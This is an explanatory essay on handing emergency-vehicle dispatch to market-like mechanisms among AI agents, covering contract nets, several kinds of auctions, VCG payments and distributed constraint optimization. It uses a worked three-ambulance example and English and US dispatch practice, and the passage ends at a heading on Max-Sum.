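# When institutions should hand collective decisions to market-like mechanisms among AI agents

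## What is handed over when software agents allocate emergency help

An ambulance trust, fire department or disaster agency has a limited number of vehicles and crews, and someone must decide which emergency each one goes to, often within a minute or two and based on a caller's hurried account. In most control rooms, a person makes that decision with the help of software. Computer scientists have proposed an alternative in which a program acts for each vehicle or crew, the programs exchange offers or messages, and a fixed set of rules turns these into a decision. A dispatch decision has several parts, and an institution considering this change can hand over some of them and keep the rest.

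### How a control room allocates now

London's ambulance service handled about 5,000 emergency calls a day in 2016, according to Schneider, Poulton and colleagues in *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch*, a study by computer scientists and a member of the service. That year's records show 1.1 million incidents and 1.5 million vehicle responses, because a patient often needs a car that arrives fast and then an ambulance that can carry them to hospital. Target response times ranged from 8 minutes for a life-threatening call to 4 hours for the mildest, and about 65% of calls in the most serious category got a response within 8 minutes.

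Call volume is only part of the difficulty. New calls come in while vehicles are already on the road, so a dispatcher (the person in the control room who assigns vehicles to calls) may send the last free ambulance to a fall and have none left for the cardiac arrest that follows. Vehicles differ in equipment and crews in training. Crews also become unavailable when their shifts end or while they wait outside hospitals to hand patients over. All of this gets worse after an earthquake. Tasks outnumber crews from the first hour, some tasks can't start until others are finished (nobody can reach the school until a bulldozer has cleared the road), and the fire service, the ambulance service and the army each answer to their own commanders.

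Dispatchers can work under very detailed rules. SECAmb's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) sets them out for one English service, the South East Coast Ambulance Service. Each dispatcher runs a desk that covers one area and watches a list of open incidents. Every Category 1 call, such as a cardiac arrest, gets the nearest available responder of any type. Category 2 calls, which can include strokes and heart attacks, get vehicles in the order the calls came in, unless a clinician has moved one to the front. A mild case that has waited two hours can go ahead of a somewhat more serious one that has waited thirty minutes. Dispatchers divert vehicles from less urgent calls to more urgent ones, and when their own desk has nothing free, they turn to the neighboring desk. They answer waiting calls even if that leaves an area without cover.

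The software on the desk suggests vehicles. Dispatchers have to check those suggestions against the map and, where it helps, ask the crew for its own arrival estimate, because traffic and weather change drive times. The procedure includes the instruction "Do not click and forget." London worked in much the same way at the time of Schneider and colleagues' study. Dispatchers could ask the system for a recommendation, but they chose the vehicles themselves.

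### Agents, bids and a small example

An *agent* is a program that acts for a vehicle, a crew, an agency or a person. In the London study, each agent acted for one emergency vehicle, planned a route on a road map and estimated how long the drive would take. An "AI agent" may be a simple bidding program like these, or it may run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent of the second kind could also read a crew's free-text notes or bargain in ordinary language.

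A *bid* is an agent's report of the time or other resources it would need for a task, or of how well it could do the task. An *allocation* is a full statement of who goes to which task. The *objective* is the quantity that the allocation should minimize or maximize, such as total travel time, with extra weight on travel to sicker patients. A *mechanism* is the fixed set of rules that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and sometimes payments. The most familiar kind is an auction in which the lowest bid wins the task.

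Suppose two calls are open and three ambulances are free. Each ambulance can take one call, and the drive times in minutes are these:

| Ambulance | To call 1 | To call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

A dispatcher who deals with call 1 first and sends the closest free vehicle picks A, which is 4 minutes away. Call 2 then gets C, which is 9 minutes away, because B is 12 minutes away. The total is 13 minutes. The best of the six possible allocations sends B to call 1 and A to call 2, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. A is the closest vehicle to both calls. Sending A rather than B to call 1 saves two minutes there but adds four at call 2, because C takes 9 minutes to reach it and A would have taken 5.

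Whether a total of 11 minutes is better than 13 depends on the objective. If a minute at call 1 counts *w* times as much as a minute at call 2, the closest-vehicle allocation totals 4*w* + 9 weighted minutes and its rival 6*w* + 5, so the closest-vehicle allocation is better when *w* is above 2. If call 1 is a cardiac arrest and call 2 a broken wrist, a *w* of 2 or less is hard to defend. SECAmb's rule for Category 1 calls amounts to a very large *w*. A service that only counts arrivals within 8 minutes, as London did for its most serious calls, would choose the 11-minute allocation, because it gets both ambulances there in time and the 13-minute allocation gets only one there.

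A dispatcher who sees both calls at once can choose the 11-minute allocation. If call 2 comes in after A has left for call 1, that allocation requires turning A round, and SECAmb's procedure allows an ambulance on its way to a Category 2 call to divert only to a more urgent one. Two strokes in quick succession would therefore get the 13-minute allocation. The rule adds a couple of minutes but presumably makes dispatch somewhat more stable, since crews do not reverse course each time a new call changes the calculation.

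### One owner or several

Every vehicle in the London study belonged to the same service, so every agent bid on that service's behalf and had no reason to misstate its bid. If A's agent overstated its drive time, the service that runs A would be worse off. The main concern is honest error, such as an out-of-date position or a closed road that the map still shows as open.

Other agents may serve different principals, meaning the people or bodies they act for. Emergency work involves many principals. SECAmb deals with neighboring ambulance trusts, volunteers who choose whether to accept a nearby cardiac arrest, private medical teams at public events, and hospitals that ask it to move patients. NHS England's *Call Triage and Dispatch* (2024), a specification for dispatch software, includes a function that shows dispatchers other trusts' vehicles so that they can assign them. Each of these bodies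 has its own patients and budget to look after, and an agent that serves one of them might do better for it by misreporting.

Hospital transfers already show this effect without software agents. SECAmb found that some patients who needed time-critical transfers had suffered badly from delays, and it said one cause was that some hospitals overused the urgent grade for patients who were not time-critical. SECAmb gives no motive in its procedure, but the overuse would lengthen the queue just as much whether it came from sincere worry or calculation. A mechanism that works well among one service's vehicles may therefore fail among several agencies, so a good result from a single-owner trial is only limited evidence about a region where five agencies bid.

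### The four powers

"Handing over the decision" can mean giving up any of four powers: setting the objective, supplying the information, computing the allocation, and overriding it.

In England much of the objective is set nationally. The 2018 report *data for ambulance dispatch*, from a King's College London project on the London service, found that national performance targets tend to shape dispatch from the top down. Each trust adds its own rules, and dispatchers have some discretion within them. To use a mechanism, someone has to turn all this into numbers, such as *w* in the example. Schneider and colleagues define a bid as a weighted sum, bid = *w*₀*f*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + …, where each *f* is a factor such as travel distance or the priority of the call, and each *w* is how much that factor counts. (Their own experiment used estimated travel time alone.) Whoever writes those weights into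 the agents partly controls the objective, even if that person is a contractor who thinks of them as technical settings.

Today the information comes from callers, call-takers, crews and vehicle trackers. In an agent system, much of it would arrive as bids. Whoever supplies the information can change the outcome without changing the objective or the arithmetic. If B's tracker is out of date and its agent reports 9 minutes to call 1 instead of 6, the best allocation appears to take 14 minutes, so a correct calculation returns the 13-minute one. London had a far worse failure of this kind in 1992. Schneider and colleagues recount that a new computer-assisted dispatch system lost track of vehicles within hours of its launch, and some calls got several ambulances while others got none.

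When people talk about automated dispatch, they usually mean computing the allocation. With three ambulances and two calls, a person can check all six possible assignments. With ten ambulances and ten calls there are 3,628,800, too many to compare by eye. Handing this step to software does not by itself require agents, because one central program with all the drive times could also search for the best allocation. Using agents needs a further reason, such as knowledge that only the crews have or a network that may fail.

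SECAmb has its own rules for overriding dispatch decisions. Senior officers on the road should not routinely overrule dispatchers, and any who do must give a reason, which goes into the notes. Disagreements go to a manager for immediate review. For Category 1 calls, the service also has a function called Auto Dispatch, and dispatchers are responsible for "reviewing and amending" its allocations. The phrase does not make clear whether the ambulance is already moving when the dispatcher looks. This matters when dispatchers are busy, because requiring their approval first would delay the ambulance, while only allowing them to cancel would let mistakes through.

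### What AI does in dispatch today

Most AI in emergency call centers handles information and exercises none of the other three powers. In December 2026, Carey's *Survey* (2026) reported a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of US 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, so fewer were actually using it. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gives a much higher share for what appears to be the same research, probably because "exploring" includes centers that have done little more than look into AI. The research came from APCO International, a professional association for people who work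 in these centers, and RapidSOS, which sells technology to them.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, calls AI a "decision-support tool" in *How is AI being integrated into emergency communications centers (ECCs)?* (2025), and its examples fit the same pattern. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant was processing up to 40% of the calls on administrative lines. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picked out keywords in live calls and alerted supervisors to critical incidents. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported in August that a dispatch center in the state planned to use AI for non-emergency calls.

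The use of AI in New Orleans comes a little closer to allocation. It screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The program doesn't assign vehicles, but if it mistook a new crash for one already reported, the new crash could be dropped before anybody allocated help to it.

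Seattle's fire department used AI to analyze medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). An APCO International working group is still drafting best practices. The topics it announced in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* include training, cybersecurity, and legal and ethical questions, but do not mention vehicle allocation by name.

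English services have gone further with the computing step, and they started early. Automatic dispatch had cut seconds from responses to cardiac arrests by about 2007, but it was still not fully in place across the country's ambulance trusts when NHS England published *Operational productivity and performance NHS Ambulance Trusts* in 2019. The 2024 software specification requires suppliers' systems to send the nearest available ambulance automatically to Category 1 and Category 2 calls. This does not prove that any trust dispatches that way. SECAmb has the function but switches it off for its duty team leaders, and it keeps dispatchers responsible for the result.

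"Nearest available" is the closest-vehicle rule from the example, and it would send A to call 1. There is no bidding or negotiation. Judging by their own documents and press reports, none of these services lets software agents allocate vehicles without a person able to step in. This is weak evidence about the rest of the world, since it comes from a handful of English and American sources.

### Four positions

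The main positions on what institutions should do differ over which of the four powers to hand to agents. Supporters of auctions and contract nets (protocols in which a manager announces a task and awards it to one of the agents that bid) would have agents supply the information as bids and let the award rule compute the allocation. Supporters of distributed optimization would drop prices, give the agents a shared objective, and have them exchange messages until they reach an allocation that scores well on it. Defenders of human command would leave allocation to a human chain of authority, as in the Incident Command System that US agencies use in disasters, and would confine software to advice. Those who favor a mechanism under human command would let software compute the allocation while people set the objective, watch the inputs, and keep the power to overrule it, with enough time and information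 to do so.

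## The case for auctions and contract nets

Supporters of auctions argue first that bids can convey knowledge the central decision-maker lacks. The crew of ambulance B may know that the ring road has just flooded, or that a nurse will take over their current patient in three minutes. The control room learns such things late, over a busy radio channel, or never. If B's agent combines all of this into one estimate, 6 minutes to call 1, the control room can compare it with A's 4 and C's 10 without knowing the reasons for any of them.

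### What a bid carries

The general argument predates computer networks. Hayek (1945) made it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing against central economic planning. Hayek allowed that a board of experts may well hold the best scientific knowledge, but only the people nearby know the circumstances of a particular time and place, such as that a machine stands idle this week or a ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics capture this knowledge poorly because their compilers have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide the case. So the decision should go to the "man on the spot". That person still has to know how a choice affects everyone else, and Hayek argued that prices supply this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users worldwide economize on it without learning whether a mine has closed or somebody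 has found a new use for the metal.

Roboticists have applied this idea directly. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005), a survey by researchers who had built several such systems, describes robots as traders, tasks as goods and virtual money as the currency. Its definition of a market-based approach includes a condition similar to Hayek's, that a robot must be able to work out the value of a task to itself without complete information about the team. An auctioneer then needs no list of who can do what, since a robot without a gripper will not bid to carry a box. The survey places auctions between central planning and letting each robot decide for itself. A single central planner could in theory find the best plan, but it needs all the data, reacts slowly and stops the whole team if it fails. Robots that act only on local knowledge are fast and robust, but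 their individually good choices can add up to a bad plan.

How far Hayek's argument applies to ambulances depends on what the bid contains. In the London study, a central computer with the same road map and vehicle positions as the agents would have produced the same drive times. Since 1945, trackers have given the center much of the local knowledge Hayek described, but his argument still holds for what the crew can see and the tracker can't. Hayek was also writing about prices that emerge from many trades as people adjust, whereas an ambulance's bid is one report that the control room uses once, within a minute. The ambulance case therefore supports the claim that sending one number reduces communication, but it gives much less support to markets in general.

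### The contract net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the oldest protocol of this family, which lets a network of separate computers divide up work without shared memory or a central controller. For each task, one machine acts as manager and another as contractor, and any machine can play either role, or both at once for different tasks.

The manager broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Each machine checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against the others it has heard about. When it is free, it bids on the most attractive one. The manager ranks the bids, sends the winner an award, and later receives a report on the result. The manager can make the award before the deadline if a satisfactory bid comes in. A contractor can also split its task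 and announce the pieces, becoming the manager for them.

Suppose the control room's program is the manager and call 1 comes in. The program announces chest pain at a certain address and invites bids from any free vehicle with a defibrillator. Bids are in minutes and due within ten seconds. A bids 4, B bids 6 and C bids 10, so the program awards the call to A. With *n* free vehicles, this takes one broadcast, *n* bids and one award, or *n* + 2 messages. Call 1 takes five messages, and call 2, with two ambulances left, takes four, which is a small load even for a poor radio link.

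Smith added several features that reduce message traffic further or handle a lack of bids. A manager that already knows the right contractor can skip the bidding and send the award directly. If nobody bids, it can ask every machine whether it is busy, ineligible, or ranks the task too low. It can then wait, loosen the conditions or do the work itself. When every machine is busy, task announcements would only clog the channel, so a machine can instead announce when it becomes free, and a manager with waiting work picks it. This suits the hours after an earthquake, when tasks are always waiting and free crews are rare. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again.

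One of Smith's design choices would need changing for ambulances. Bids are binding, and a machine can have more than one open at a time, so it may win two tasks and have to queue one. A delay that is only a nuisance in computing could kill a patient waiting for an ambulance. Smith, who called the design choices tentative, recognized the problem and described two alternatives. Contractors could refuse awards, which takes more messages, or have only one bid open at a time, which causes delay.

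The deeper weakness is that the manager considers one announcement at a time. If call 1 comes first, A wins it with a bid of 4 minutes and C then wins call 2 with 9, for a total of 13. If call 2 comes first, A wins it with 5 and B wins call 1 with 6, for a total of 11. The totals differ even though the bids are honest in both cases, because the manager can't tell from the bids for call 1 how much call 2 will need A. Smith thought the protocol best suited to fairly independent tasks, and two calls that compete for the same ambulance are not independent.

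### Auctions over several calls at once

If two calls for bids are open at the same time, agents can bid on both. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) analyzes one way to do this for robots that must visit a set of targets. In each round, every robot bids on every open target, and only the lowest bid overall wins its target. The robots then bid again on the remaining targets.

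A robot's bid for a target is the *extra* distance that target would add to its route. If *T* is the set of targets the robot has already won and PC(*T*) is the length of its shortest path through them, its bid for a new target *t* is PC(*T* with *t* added) − PC(*T*). Suppose a robot is on a line with one target 2 meters to its left and two more 2 and 3 meters to its right. It first bids 2, 2 and 3. Once it has won the target 2 meters to the right, it bids 1 for the one just beyond, and 4 for the one on the left because it would have to turn around. The bids therefore reflect some of the ways in which one task can increase or reduce the extra travel another requires.

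Each robot needs to send only its best bid, and after an award only the winner and the others that bid on the same target have to bid again. In the ambulance example, A bids 4 minutes for call 1, B bids 6 for call 1, and C bids 9 for call 2. A wins call 1. B then bids 12 for call 2, but C wins it with its earlier bid of 9. The auction settles both calls with four bids and a total of 13 minutes, but it makes the same mistake as the dispatcher who sends the closest vehicle.

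Koenig and colleagues proved that such mistakes never make the robots' total travel more than twice the smallest possible total. The idea is that a robot can always add a target by making a detour from some stop on its route and back, which adds at most twice the distance between them. Together, the detours are at most twice the length of the shortest network that links every target to some robot, and no set of routes can be shorter than that network. They also found a case where the auction reaches 1.5 times the optimum, so the true worst case lies between 1.5 and 2. In their experiments, total travel was close to optimal.

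The guarantee depends on the rebidding. If the robots instead bid once on every target in parallel, the total distance can be any number of times longer than the shortest possible. Suppose ten robots are each 20 meters from their own target, and the targets are 1 meter apart in a row. Every robot wins the target opposite it and the team travels 200 meters, though one robot could have visited all ten targets in 29 meters. In the ambulance example, the parallel auction gives A both calls, though A can answer only one.

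The bound depends on assumptions that don't hold for ambulances. Travel time between two points must be the same for every vehicle and in both directions, and never longer than the time through a third point. Each vehicle must also be able to go on from one target to the next. Suppose C is off duty, and B would need 90 minutes to reach call 2 because the only nearby bridge won't bear its weight. The sequential auction still sends A to call 1 and B to call 2, for a total of 94 minutes against a possible 11. A robot in A's place would have gone on to call 2 after call 1, adding at most 9 minutes (4 back to its starting point and 5 onward), but an ambulance would already have a patient on board.

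The guarantee also depends on the objective. The factor of two applies to total travel. Dias and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as the team grows if the aim is to make the slowest arrival as early as possible. A service that counts arrivals within 8 minutes has a third objective.

Changing the award rule can fix the example. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) describes a rule that first awards the task that would suffer most if its best bidder went elsewhere, measured by the gap between its lowest and second-lowest bids. The gap is 6 − 4 = 2 minutes for call 1 and 9 − 5 = 4 minutes for call 2. Call 2 therefore goes first and gets A, call 1 gets B, and the total is 11 minutes. In the paper's experiments, the rule beat the standard auction in three of four combinations of objective and capacity limit, so it is a better default but doesn't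 guarantee a better result.

*Combinatorial auctions* remove the mistake altogether. Each agent bids on bundles of tasks, and the auctioneer chooses the set of bundles that covers every task at the lowest total cost. If every agent bids its true cost on every bundle, the result is optimal. But ten tasks make 1,023 possible bundles and thirty make more than a billion. Each bid may require solving a routing problem, and no known method chooses the winners quickly in every large case. Practical systems therefore limit the bundles that agents can bid on. *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control* (Koenig, 2007) describes auctions that award a few tasks per round to agents that bid on small bundles. The number of bids per agent in each round then stays constant however many tasks there are, and the team's costs can be substantially lower than with single-item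 bids.

None of this complexity is necessary when each ambulance takes one call. The auctioneer can collect all six bids and pick the 11-minute allocation over the 13-minute one. Standard methods for this "assignment problem" can find the best allocation for ten ambulances and ten calls almost instantly, so computing time is a poor reason to accept a slower response. The problem gets hard when a vehicle does several jobs in a row or a job needs several crews.

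### An auction without an auctioneer

After an earthquake, autonomous vehicles may lose contact with their control room. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed auctions for fleets in which each vehicle can communicate only with its neighbors. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, each vehicle keeps its own list of the best bid it has received for each task and which vehicle made it, so no central auctioneer has to collect the bids.

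The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle builds a bundle of tasks, repeatedly adding the one that raises its score most, provided its bid beats the best bid for that task on its list of known bids, until the bundle is full. In the second, neighbors exchange lists. A vehicle that finds itself outbid drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the lost one. Then it builds again. When the lists stop changing, every task has at most one owner and all the vehicles agree on who that is.

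Suppose A and B can reach each other by radio, as can B and C, but A and C can't. A claims call 1 with 4 minutes, B claims call 1 with 6, and C claims call 2 with 9. After one exchange, B knows that A has beaten it on call 1 and that its own 12 minutes for call 2 would lose to C, so it makes no further claim. In the next exchange, B relays A's claim to C and C's claim to A. A takes call 1 and C takes call 2, for a total of 13 minutes. The algorithm reaches the same allocation as a step-by-step greedy auction in which all the agents could hear each other. The number of exchanges is at most the number of tasks times the number of relay steps across the network, which is four here.

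Choi and colleagues guarantee at least half of the best possible score, provided that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because of the others in its bundle. This differs from guaranteeing at most twice the shortest travel time. If the score is 20 points per answered call minus the total minutes of travel, the 13-minute allocation scores 27 and the 11-minute one scores 29, so the first gets 93% of the best score. That percentage would be higher if each call were worth 100 points.

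New calls are another difficulty, because the original algorithm has to discard the existing allocation and start over when a task arrives. An MIT thesis, *Decentralized task allocation for dynamic, time-sensitive tasks*, extends it with partial replanning, so that vehicles give up only some of their assigned tasks. An emergency service would need something similar because new calls keep arriving. Lost messages also cause problems, which belong in the discussion of faults and attacks.

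### Paying for honest bids

So far every agent has reported its true drive time, but a private ambulance company might not. Suppose the region pays each winner its bid, at one pound a minute. B's agent would earn nothing above its costs by bidding its true time of 6 for call 1, so it bids higher. If it guesses that 9 is safe and bids that, the 11-minute allocation appears to cost £14. The region then chooses the allocation that costs £13, and B loses a call it should have had.

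The *VCG auction*, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, removes agents' reason to guess what others will bid. It chooses the allocation with the lowest total reported cost. It then pays each winner the extra cost that its absence would impose on the others, which is the lowest total cost they could achieve without it minus their total cost in the chosen allocation.

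| Ambulance | Best total without it | Cost to the others with it there | Payment | Its own drive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without A, the best option is to send B to call 1 and C to call 2, which takes 15 minutes. When A takes part, B spends 6 minutes, so A receives 15 − 6 = 9. Without B, the best option is to send A to call 1 and C to call 2, which takes 13 minutes. When B takes part, A spends 5 minutes, so B receives 13 − 5 = 8.

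B's payment of 8 is calculated without using its own bid. If B bids 7, it still wins and gets 8, but if it bids 9, it loses the call and its gain of 2. A does no better by exaggerating. If A's agent reports 8 minutes to call 2, the mechanism sends it to call 1 instead and pays it 15 − 9 = 6 for a 4-minute drive, so A's gain falls from 4 to 2.

The general proof is short. An agent's gain is its payment minus its true cost, which comes to

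(best total for the others without it) − (cost to the others in the chosen allocation + its own true cost).

The agent's report can't change the first term. The second term is the total cost of the chosen allocation, counting this agent's true cost and the others' reported costs. When the agent reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses the allocation that minimizes this total. So the agent does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

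The proof uses several assumptions, and emergency work strains most of them.

The agent must care only about money and its own costs, and it must be able to value those costs in money. A hospital that wants its own patient moved first also cares which call gets answered, and a payment for minutes of driving doesn't account for that. Each agent must also bid independently, because two companies that coordinate their bids can defeat the rule (see the discussion of collusion).

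The mechanism must find the true optimum, or bidders may gain by lying. Suppose it chooses the allocation with the sequential auction, then sets VCG-style payments by rerunning the auction without each winner in turn. If the agents bid honestly, A takes call 1, receives 15 − 9 = 6 for a 4-minute drive, and gains 2. If A's agent claims that call 1 is 7 minutes away, the lowest bid becomes its 5 for call 2. A then wins call 2, B takes call 1, and A receives 15 − 6 = 9 for a 5-minute drive and gains 4. In this instance the lie also produces the better allocation, but a region that depends on bidders to outthink its algorithm has lost the simplicity it wanted from the auction.

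An auction needs someone else who can do the work. Suppose C is off duty again. Without A, B answers call 1 and nobody answers call 2, so A's payment equals the penalty the institution has set for an unanswered call. If it has set no penalty, the payment is undefined. If the penalty is 500 minutes, A receives 500 for a 5-minute drive. In a disaster, with more tasks than crews, almost every winner is in A's position, so the payments mostly reflect the institution's own estimate of the harm of leaving people without help.

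Finally, somebody has to fund the payments. In the example, the region pays 17 for 11 minutes of driving. The same agents also must not meet again in auctions where today's bids affect tomorrow's. An ambulance company that bids every day may accept a worse result this morning to influence its rivals' later bids or to be in a good position for the afternoon, and the single-round proof does not cover this.

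### When one institution owns every bidder

If London's ambulance service ran a VCG auction among its own vehicles, it would pay A's 9 to itself. It could record the payment in a ledger, but a program has no use for money, and whoever wrote its bidding rule could just as easily have made it report the true drive time. Koenig and colleagues write that strategic behavior is not an issue in robot teams because the same party controls the auction and the robots' preferences.

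Prices inside a single institution can also put unlike things on one scale. A rescue team may have to choose between a slow truck and a fast helicopter, and a common unit lets an auctioneer compare a request for one with a request for the other. But somebody has to choose the exchange rates, and whoever does so sets the institution's objective, even if the choice is described in commercial terms.

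Without money, the auction is a calculation. The sequential auction repeatedly makes whichever award adds least to the total, and Koenig and colleagues describe it as hill-climbing, a search that always takes the best next step. A single program with the six drive times would make the same awards in the same order. Because it has all the numbers, it could also keep searching past the first decent answer and find a total of 11 minutes. A combinatorial auction is even closer to central planning, because everyone sends their figures to one auctioneer, which solves one large optimization problem.

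So a single-owner service still needs another reason to use agents, such as crews' local knowledge, a fragile network or a heavy computing load that the vehicles can share. All three may apply in a wrecked city, but perhaps none would in an ordinary control room with working trackers and a fast computer. Dias and colleagues, who favor markets, concede that a market can be harder to build and give poorer solutions than a fully centralized approach where one is feasible.

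Incentives can also come to matter under a single owner. If a trust starts charging its stations for the calls they decline, or ranking them by response time, station managers have a reason to slant their reports.

### Jobs that need several crews

Critics have a good objection from disaster response, where getting someone out of a collapsed building may take a search team, a crane with its operator, and medics, all at the same time. An auction that sells one task at a time to one bidder handles this badly. The medics can't sensibly price the job until they know whether the crane is coming, and the crane's agent needs to know the same about the medics. A simple auction may also leave a crane at one site and its operator at another. Dias and colleagues called tight coordination, in which robots must interact continuously while they work, extremely challenging, and reported that designers seldom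 used markets for it. Some used an auction to recruit the team and a less demanding method to run the joint work. In an experimental system called Hoplites, robots broadcast their plans, coordinated locally when that was easy, and negotiated joint plans when it was not.

Supporters answer that agents can make more detailed bids. *Market Based Adaptive Resource Allocation for Distributed Rescue Teams* (Airy, Mullen and Yen, 2009) presents a combinatorial auction in which teams from different organizations bid on bundles, such as a helicopter with its pilot, and can name alternatives. In its hurricane example, one team is delivering food by helicopter, worth 300 points, and another is repairing a levee by boat, worth 400. When people need rescuing, a third team bids 500 for a helicopter or 400 for a boat, but not both. The auction gives the helicopter to the rescue team, which stops the food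 delivery but raises the total from 700 to 900.

The outcome depends on those points, and Airy and colleagues acknowledge that assigning them in a rescue can raise moral and ethical concerns. They took the points as given and assumed that the teams bid truthfully. In their simulation, agents for relief organizations received 100 tasks on a square grid. There were one to three of each kind of resource, and a new task arrived every 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The auction subtracted the cost of moving a resource from the value of its new use. It produced more total value than never moving a resource in use or letting each team decide whether to give one up. With enough resources and a moderate flow of tasks, it came close to an upper limit that ignored moving costs.

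Another reply lets several agents join one task. In Braquet and Bakolas (2021), *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent bids the value it would add to the team's total by joining, and bidding takes at most as many rounds as there are agents. The value of a task rises with the chance that at least one agent completes it. If a rescue is worth 100 and each crew alone has a 60% chance of success, the first crew adds 60, a second adds 24 and a third 9.6, before travel costs. That spreads crews sensibly over many sites. But it assumes that one crew could do the job alone, which isn't true of the collapsed building. If it takes two crews to lift a slab, the first crew to consider the job would add nothing by joining, so it bids nothing, and the second does the same for the same reason. Only a joint bid, or a bundle, would assign both crews to the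 job.

The last reply is to hold the auction again. A robot that breaks down can put its tasks back up for auction, and if it goes silent, the others can notice that its regular signals have stopped and auction its tasks themselves. Dias and colleagues judge that markets handle such failures gracefully, though as of 2005 nobody had run one on more than a few robots. Repeated auctions can also pull crews off half-finished work. In the simulation by Airy and colleagues, when resources were scarce and tasks arrived quickly, resources changed hands so often that the cost of moving them offset the gains, and the auction did only marginally better than the alternatives. A disaster agency faces the same conditions in the first hours after an earthquake.

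## The case for distributed optimization without prices

Payments have no effect in an auction among one service's own vehicles, so supporters of distributed optimization conclude that responders on the same side need only a shared objective, without prices or rivals.

In *Decentralised Coordination in RoboCup Rescue*, Ramchurn, Farinelli, Macarthur and colleagues (2010) argue for doing without a control center where possible, because a central allocator is a single point of failure and responders with limited battery power and little long-range radio should communicate only locally. They add that no single agency has all the capabilities needed to save victims, unblock roads and put out fires, so agents from different agencies have to form teams.

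### The problem in formal terms

Researchers usually model this as a *distributed constraint optimization problem*, or DCOP. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2018), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, a survey of the field, define it by five things:

- a finite set of agents
- a finite set of variables, each of which stands for one decision
- a domain for each variable, which is the finite list of values it can take
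- a set of cost functions, each of which depends on some of the variables and returns a cost, or the symbol ⊥ if the combination is forbidden
- an ownership function, which gives control of each variable to one agent

A solution gives every variable a value such that no cost function returns ⊥, and the best solution has the lowest sum of costs. A *hard constraint* is a cost function that returns only 0 or ⊥.

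In the running example, the agents for ambulances A, B and C each own one variable with three possible values: go to call 1, go to call 2, or stay. Each ambulance has a cost function that returns its drive time in minutes for these values, which is 4, 5 or 0 for A, 6, 12 or 0 for B, and 10, 9 or 0 for C. Two hard constraints require exactly one ambulance to go to each call. The constraint for call 1 returns 0 if exactly one variable has the value "call 1" and ⊥ otherwise. Of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, six satisfy both constraints, and the best of these has a total drive time of 11 minutes.

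With four calls and three ambulances, every combination would be forbidden. A disaster agency would therefore have to replace "exactly one" with a finite penalty for each unanswered call, and someone would have to choose that penalty, as in the auction.

Each agent knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables, and it communicates only with agents that share one of those functions. B's agent never needs A's drive times. In a large region, most ambulances never compete for the same call, so each agent communicates with few others, which accounts for much of the algorithms' speed.

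### Exact algorithms and their cost

A *complete* algorithm always finds the best solution. One such algorithm, DPOP (Distributed Pseudo-tree Optimization Procedure), first arranges the agents in a tree so that any two agents that share a cost function are on the same branch. The three ambulances all share the constraints, so their tree is a chain, for instance with A at the top, B in the middle and C at the bottom.

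The agents then pass tables of drive times up the chain. For each of the nine combinations of A's and B's choices, C's agent computes the least drive time C would have to add. If A takes call 1 and B stays, C must drive 9 minutes to call 2. If A takes call 2 and B takes call 1, C adds nothing. If A and B both stay, C can't answer two calls, so the entry is ⊥. B's agent adds B's drive times to this table, picks the choice with the lowest total for each of A's options, and sends A's agent the three totals. B and C together need 9 minutes if A takes call 1, 6 if A takes call 2, and 15 if A stays. With A's own drive included, the totals are 13, 11 and 15. A therefore takes call 2 and passes its choice down the chain, B takes call 1, and C stays. The procedure takes four messages.

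But the tables can get very large, with up to *d*ʷ entries, where *d* is the number of values per variable and *w*, the *induced width*, is roughly the number of agents higher up whose choices a branch depends on. C's table has 3² = 9 entries. If ten ambulances can each reach any of ten calls, each variable has 11 values and the table at the bottom of the chain has 11⁹ entries, or about 2.4 billion.

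ADOPT (Asynchronous Distributed Optimization) uses less memory than DPOP. Its agents also form a tree, but they try out values one at a time, sending their choices down and cost estimates up. Each agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of its part of the tree, and the search ends when the two bounds meet. ADOPT's messages are smaller than DPOP's, but it may need many more of them, because in the worst case the agents must work through all *d*ⁿ combinations, where *n* is the number of variables. That is 27 combinations in the example and about 26 billion for ten ambulances and ten calls.

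Finding the best solution to a DCOP is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If the links between agents form a tree, *w* is 1 and DPOP is efficient. A rural service where most calls are within reach of only one or two ambulances may come close to this, but crowded cities are much harder. These general algorithms also ignore the structure that lets a central program solve assignment problems quickly. Neither DPOP nor ADOPT is built to give a usable answer if stopped early, and dispatchers often can't wait for them to finish.

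### Max-Sum

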